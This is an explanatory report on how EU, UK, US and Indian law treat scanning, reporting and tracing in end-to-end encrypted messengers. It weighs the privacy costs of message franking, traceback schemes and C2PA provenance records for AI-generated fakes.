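EU privacy law normally prohibits messaging companies from scanning their users' messages. A temporary exception let companies look for child sexual abuse voluntarily, but it expired on April 3, 2026, because the EU's institutions couldn't agree on an extension in time. They adopted a new exception, Regulation 2026/1881, in July. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, explains that the new exception lasts until April 3, 2028, and expressly excludes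 end-to-end encrypted communications.

The permanent law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control", is still under negotiation. The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have allowed authorities to order scanning even in encrypted services. By June 2026, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content.

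Governments and Parliament still disagree about scanning elsewhere. At least nine governments want to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for known material, which would leave out newly generated images.

The exclusion of encrypted chats is less certain than it looked in the summer. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports on a leaked document in which Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, proposes removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The change wouldn't oblige Signal or WhatsApp to scan anything, but a company that wanted to scan could claim a legal basis.

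As of December 5, 2026, the negotiators have not reached an agreement. They plan to finish on December 8, but Reuter considers it far from certain that they will. The IWF is pressing for a quick result and has warned the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). If the talks fail, the interim rules, which exclude encrypted messages, continue.

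### The UK: duties for public content, and a power in reserve

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 doesn't ban end-to-end encryption or mention it directly. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends hash matching in its codes of practice and has recently extended this to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The measure covers content communicated publicly. Under Ofcom's guidance, messages in an encrypted group can count as public if the group is very large, which Carol's group of 80 probably isn't.

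A service also doesn't have to match hashes if this isn't technically feasible. The IWF complains that Ofcom hasn't clearly defined the threshold for feasibility, so an encrypted messenger could use the exception to avoid the duty. The IWF wrote its paper on upload prevention partly to counter claims that matching isn't feasible, by showing that the technology exists.

Ofcom has a stronger power under section 121 of the Act, which lets it issue a notice requiring a particular service to use accredited technology to find CSAM, including in private messages. The technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government has approved. An encrypted messenger that received such a notice would in practice have to adopt client-side scanning or end its encryption.

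### The US: removal within 48 hours

US law doesn't require companies to look for CSAM, so it doesn't require client-side scanning either. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 adds a duty to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including "digital forgeries" made with AI. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from that person, and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of.

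Whether the Act covers encrypted chats is unsettled. It applies to services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and its definition mentions messages. It exempts email but not encrypted services. A messaging company could argue that a private chat isn't a forum, while a victim could answer that Congress exempted email and could have exempted messaging services too.

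Even if the duty applies, the platform can't search for the image, and a victim who isn't in the group can't show the platform which message to remove. If a member reported the message, removing it from the other members' phones would still require something like the retraction requests that Mahy proposes for MIMI. The Act doesn't cover Alice's video, because it shows nothing intimate.

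## What do these schemes cost in privacy, and could governments widen their use?

Scanning software can affect everyone who uses a messenger. Reports, traces and provenance records affect fewer people, but most of them have no say in it. Carol alone decided to report the fake video, though the report also affects Alice, Bob, the other group members and the election official in the video.

### Who is exposed, and who agreed to it

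The table lists what others could learn about each person, and who would learn it.

| Person | From a franked report | From a trace | From a provenance record or the AI company's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who made the video and sent it first | Nothing, because Carol reports a different chat | Her account, to the platform or moderator | Her account, to the AI company; anything the manifest says about her, to everyone who has the file |
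| Bob, who forwarded it | His account, what he sent and when, to the moderator | His place in the chain, under path traceback; nothing more under source tracking | Nothing, unless his app signs a new record |
| Carol, who reported it | Her account and any of her own messages that she includes, to the moderator (some designs hide her account) | Usually nothing more | That she has a copy, if her phone looks up a lost manifest in a repository |
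| The other group members | Any of their messages in the report | That they received the video, under tree traceback | The same as for Carol |
| The official in the video | The official's likeness, to whoever reviews the report | Nothing more | The original footage, if the manifest or the log contains it |

Carol's consent is a good defence of franking when it comes to Bob's privacy, because he chose to send her the video and she was always free to repeat what he sent. The defence is weaker for the rest of the group. If she reports the whole group on WhatsApp, the company receives the last five messages, which might include a neighbour's remark about his health. Reporting a single message avoids this.

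The reporting user's consent doesn't extend to a trace. Kamara and colleagues describe a chain in which someone 1,000 links from the first sender reports a message. Under path traceback, that report reveals that the previous 999 recipients had it. The message was hardly a secret by then, but the trace adds a list of who passed it on. If the message was a joke about a minister, that list could be far more sensitive than the content.

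The person shown in the content usually isn't in the chat and may not know the content exists. An official shown in a fake video may want as many people as possible to examine it. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her may want it gone without more strangers seeing it, but if someone else reports it, a reviewer will see it without anyone asking her. She may still prefer that to having the picture keep circulating.

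### How a provenance record can identify someone

Press photographers often want their names in a manifest because it gives them credit, but the same record can endanger a witness. Suppose a clerk in an election office films a colleague altering ballots, and her phone signs everything she records with the same key. She removes her name and sends the clip to a journalist. Anyone with both the clip and a holiday photo she posted under her own name can see that the same key signed them, without a court order or help from the phone's manufacturer.

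Using AI can make this worse. If the clerk uses an AI tool to blur the faces of bystanders, the company may log the edit under her account. The new manifest may also include the original photo's manifest, which can contain a thumbnail with the faces still visible. If someone uses AI to make a parody of a politician, the manifest can include the prompt, and investigators could use the time of generation to find the right entry in the company's log.

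The simplest remedy is to make identity optional. C2PA doesn't require a manifest to name anyone, so the clerk's app could leave out her name and location by default. People could still link her files through the key. She could also have less choice about including her name if newsrooms began to distrust files without one.

One-time certificates deal with the linking:

1. The clerk's phone makes a batch of key pairs and proves to a certificate authority that it is a genuine phone running the genuine camera app.

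2. The authority issues a separate certificate for each public key. None of the certificates contains her name or a device number.

3. The phone signs each recording with a new key, then deletes the private half.

Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new key for each photograph, so that nobody can link two of a person's photographs by comparing their signatures. The authority that issues the certificates could still keep a list of which phone received which ones, and a court could demand that list. Cryptography can prevent the authority from keeping such a list by letting it sign certificates without seeing them. But if a thief extracted keys from one phone and used them to sign fakes, the authority wouldn't know which certificates to cancel.

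A third remedy is to prove that AI made a file and reveal nothing else. Manifests allow part of this because the company signs a list of hashes, one for each statement. An app could delete the statement that contains the prompt but leave its hash in the list, and the signature would remain valid. Someone could still guess a short prompt and compare its hash with the one in the list, unless the tool had hashed the prompt together with a random number, as franking does with a message.

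A zero-knowledge proof could hide more. Alice's phone would attach to the video a proof that it has a manifest that is validly signed by some company on the trust list, contains the video's hash, and says that AI made the video. Carol would see the label but not the company, the time or the prompt. The proof needn't be very large, because Carol's phone can hash the video and the proof has to cover only the manifest. But if the messenger has compressed the video, the hash no longer matches, and a proof that also covered the compression would take far more computing.

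None of these remedies changes what the AI company knows. Alice's account stays in the log for as long as the company keeps it, which helps with tracing her fake but also exposes a satirist in the same way.

### A leak, a betrayal and an order

If someone breaks into the moderator's servers, no scheme protects the reports stored there, because the moderator needs readable copies to judge them. Deleting reports soon after a decision limits how many are exposed, and anonymous reporting keeps the reporting user's name out of the files. Unreported messages remain encrypted under every scheme.

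The effect of a stolen key varies much more. With Facebook's franking, the thief could check old stamps and forge new ones, but couldn't use the key to read messages. A stolen key would reveal more under source tracking and Hecate, where the first sender's name travels with each forwarded message, encrypted under a key that belongs to the platform or the moderator. If the thief published that key, everyone who had received Alice's video could read her name from the data on their own phone, without any report. Changing keys often would limit this to the records made under the stolen key. Designs that split the power to identify a sender, such as Pattison and Hopper's committee of moderators, are safer because one break-in isn't enough to identify anyone.

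With path traceback, the platform records which accounts each row of its table belongs to, so anyone who stole the table could see who had been messaging whom.

Suppose the journalist forwards the clerk's genuine clip to an editor, who posts it to a group, where a party official reports it hoping to expose the leaker. Ordinary franking reveals only who posted it to the group. Source tracking, which protects people in the middle of a chain, is the worst design for the clerk because it identifies her directly. Path traceback reveals the journalist and the editor as well. The moderator, not the party official, receives this information, so the clerk's safety depends on what the moderator does with it and who can demand it.

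A threshold protects the source while only a few people have the clip. If the clip becomes national news, it will pass almost any threshold, and that is when officials will most want to find the source. The journalist can protect the source better by saving the clip and sending it as a new file, so that a trace ends with the journalist. People like Alice escape tracing through the same gap, so closing it to catch more deceivers would also expose more sources.

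No design protects the clerk if the journalist betrays her, since he knows who sent him the clip. Franking can at most prevent him from proving cryptographically to the public that she sent it.

A government that demands traces is the hardest threat to design against, because it can give the platform orders. With franking alone, police need a cooperative recipient for each step and learn about one sender at a time. Once a platform has built source tracking or traceback, police need only one recipient and one order, and if a video has gone viral, they have probably received a copy themselves. Complaint thresholds don't help much, because a platform that cooperates with the police can ignore them. Requiring several bodies to approve each trace protects users better, provided that the same government can't compel them all. The guarantee in Branco and colleagues' hop tracking signatures holds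 even if the server is malicious, but nobody is close to deploying them.

The best-tested protection is for a service to have almost no user data to hand over, as Signal showed in its answer to the grand jury subpoena. A government can respond by ordering the service to change its design, as India has tried to do.

### India's rule on the first originator

Rule 4(2) of India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 requires messengers with more than 5 million registered users in the country to help identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or another competent authority orders it. The rules came into force on May 26, 2021, according to ThePrint.

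The government has a serious reason for wanting this, since false rumours on messaging apps have led to mob attacks in India. Asking each person where a message came from fails as soon as someone refuses to answer. The rule applies only to serious offences, such as those against public order or involving child sexual abuse material, that carry at least five years in prison. Authorities aren't supposed to use it when a less intrusive method would work, and the messaging service doesn't have to disclose the contents of any message.

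Those limits apply to each order, but the messaging provider can't know in advance which message the police will ask about, so it has to make every message traceable.

Kamara and colleagues describe two methods that the government put forward. One adds the originator's identity, in encrypted form, to the metadata of every message. This resembles source tracking and exposes only the first sender. The other is a database of hashes:

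1. Alice's phone hashes the video and sends the hash to the platform along with the encrypted message.

2. The platform stores the hash with her account and the time.

3. The police submit a copy of the video. The platform hashes it, searches the database and returns the earliest account with that hash.

The second method is much worse for privacy, and better engineering can't fix this. For the search to work, identical messages must produce the same hash no matter who sends them. But then anyone with the database can hash a sentence such as "He admits the count is rigged" and get a list of everybody who sent it, whether or not anyone complained. Mixing a random number into each hash would prevent this, but it would also prevent the search. Storage is a smaller problem, since 32-byte hashes for 100 billion messages a day would take up 3.2 terabytes daily, which a company like Meta could afford.

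The database would also be easy to evade, because an ordinary hash changes if Alice alters one pixel. It would work best against people who forward things without thinking.

Kamara and colleagues point out that "first originator" is unclear in any case. If the true originator is abroad, the Indian rule treats the first person to send the message within India as the originator. If Alice had received the video from a friend abroad and believed it, the law would treat her as the originator even though someone else made it.

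### Does franking already contain a tracing system?

WhatsApp said in 2021 that experts had determined traceability breaks end-to-end encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, disputed this in *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*. He objected that WhatsApp cited only legal and social non-profits, and that its parent company already ran something close to a tracing system.

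Every message in Facebook's Secret Conversations had a franking tag and a stamp, whether or not anybody wanted to report it. Kobeissi argued that the police could use these to trace a text. They would submit it with its nonce, stamp and context, Facebook would check them exactly as it would check an abuse report, and the timestamps would show which message came first. In his view, confirming the sender wouldn't reveal a secret in the way that a wiretap does, because the police already have the text. He thought this would need only "minor changes" to the app.

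The difficulty is that only Carol still has the nonce (the random number N_F) for Bob's message. The platform would also have to start storing tags. The table shows what the platform could learn if it kept every tag with its context and the police supplied the exact text.

| What else the platform has | What it can learn about the text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, since it would have to guess a 256-bit number for each tag |
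| Carol's nonce | That Bob sent it to Carol |
| Carol's nonce and Bob's | That Bob sent it to Carol, and that Alice sent it to Bob |
| An app that reuses the nonce when someone forwards a message, and Carol's nonce | Everyone who forwarded it, and the first sender |
| An app that computes the nonce from the message | Everyone who sent it, with no help from any recipient |

If the app is unchanged, Kobeissi's procedure is a series of voluntary reports. Sorting tags by date finds the earliest sender only among messages whose recipients have supplied their nonces, so if Bob refuses to supply his, the search can't go back past him.

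The last two rows are possible versions of the "minor changes". They would take few lines of code but would alter the privacy of every message. If forwards reused the nonce, they could all have the same tag, and the platform could track a message from account to account, without reading it, before anyone reported it. Computing the nonce from the message would recreate India's hash database. Kobeissi also suggested that Facebook could share its stamping key with the Indian government. That would let officials check and forge stamps themselves, but it wouldn't give them any nonces.

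Even without those changes, storing the tags would reduce privacy. The tags reveal nothing about message content, but the context stored with them would amount to a permanent log of who wrote to whom and when. WhatsApp says it doesn't routinely keep such a log.

Kobeissi was right that tracing is possible without reading everyone's messages, since source tracking does it. WhatsApp's claim was too sweeping if it meant that no such design could exist. But Kobeissi was wrong that the protocol could stay the same. The agreement among experts also looked stronger soon afterwards. In a technical analysis in August 2021, Kamara, a computer scientist at Brown University, and his colleagues reached the same conclusion as WhatsApp. Their objection is about consent, so it holds however well the cryptography hides everything else.

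### The court case and the wider pressure

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021. A spokesperson said that tracing would mean keeping "a fingerprint of every single message". Supreme Today's *WhatsApp threatens to exit India over encryption rules* (2024) reports the company's argument that the rule violates the rights to privacy and free speech and goes beyond what the Information Technology Act allows. WhatsApp also asked the court to rule out criminal liability for failing to comply.

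On March 22, 2024, the Supreme Court transferred a batch of related cases to Delhi. At a hearing the next month, WhatsApp's lawyer, Tejas Karia, argued that WhatsApp would have to "keep a complete chain" and store millions of messages for years, according to News Sniffer's *WhatsApp threatens to exit India*. The judges replied that privacy rights aren't absolute and that a balance was necessary. Karia was describing the most burdensome way to comply. Source tracking wouldn't require storing the chain, but it would still make every message traceable.

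The case has moved slowly since then. On January 8, 2026, the Delhi High Court moved *Foundation for Independent Journalism v. Union of India* (2021), the batch of cases that includes WhatsApp's petition, to a different bench without Justice Tejas Karia. The order gave no reason, but Karia had argued for WhatsApp before becoming a judge. The challenge was still pending in August, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026). On December 2, Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026) reported that WhatsApp was still fighting the rule in court. After more than five years, no court has decided whether India can require tracing.

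Naregal looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case about an order that would have helped the authorities decode communications. Privacy International's *Podchasov v. Russia* reports that in February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. The judgment doesn't bind Indian courts. It also concerned decoding messages, and India can reply that a trace only names the sender of a message the police already have.

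India has also increased the pressure in other ways. The government wants WhatsApp to stop working when someone removes the phone's SIM card. It rejected WhatsApp's offer to do this only for high-risk users and set a deadline of December 31, according to *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). *India widens its usernames crackdown to Telegram and Signal* (Stan, 2026) reports that the IT ministry told WhatsApp in July to pause its plan for usernames, then sent similar notices to Telegram and Signal.

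These demands would make a trace more powerful, even though they don't involve tracing. A trace ends at an account, and Alice might have opened hers with a borrowed number. If the account worked only while the registered SIM was in the phone, the police could more easily identify the person using it.

Police can already ask about people around a suspect. Bar and Bench's *Delhi HC flags privacy concerns after police seek info on WhatsApp contacts* (2026) describes a police request for the contacts saved by a man accused of sending hoax bomb threats. The judge was concerned about privacy and asked WhatsApp to respond. A service that refuses an order could be blocked as well as fined. Saxena's *S.69A IT Act Empowers Centre To Block Entire Intermediary Platform* (2026) reports that in June the Delhi High Court upheld the government's power to block an entire platform, in a case Telegram had brought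 over a temporary ban. Blocking WhatsApp would cut it off from more than 500 million users in India, but would also be very unpopular.

Brazil came close to a similar rule. A 2020 bill known as the "Fake News Law" would have required a form of traceability and made services keep large amounts of user data. The Partnership for Information and Democracy's *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026) explains that the bill tried to get around encryption by requiring services to retain metadata, and reports that it was eventually withdrawn after civil society groups campaigned against it. One objection was that the times and participants of a conversation can reveal as much as its content. Another was that a later government with less respect for the law would inherit the data.

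Experts interviewed in *India's tussle with WhatsApp over usernames* (Bhattacharya, 2026) warn that other governments may copy India's demands if messengers give in to them. They were discussing usernames, but the argument applies more strongly to tracing, because a company that has built a tracing system for one country can no longer tell the next one that tracing is technically impossible.
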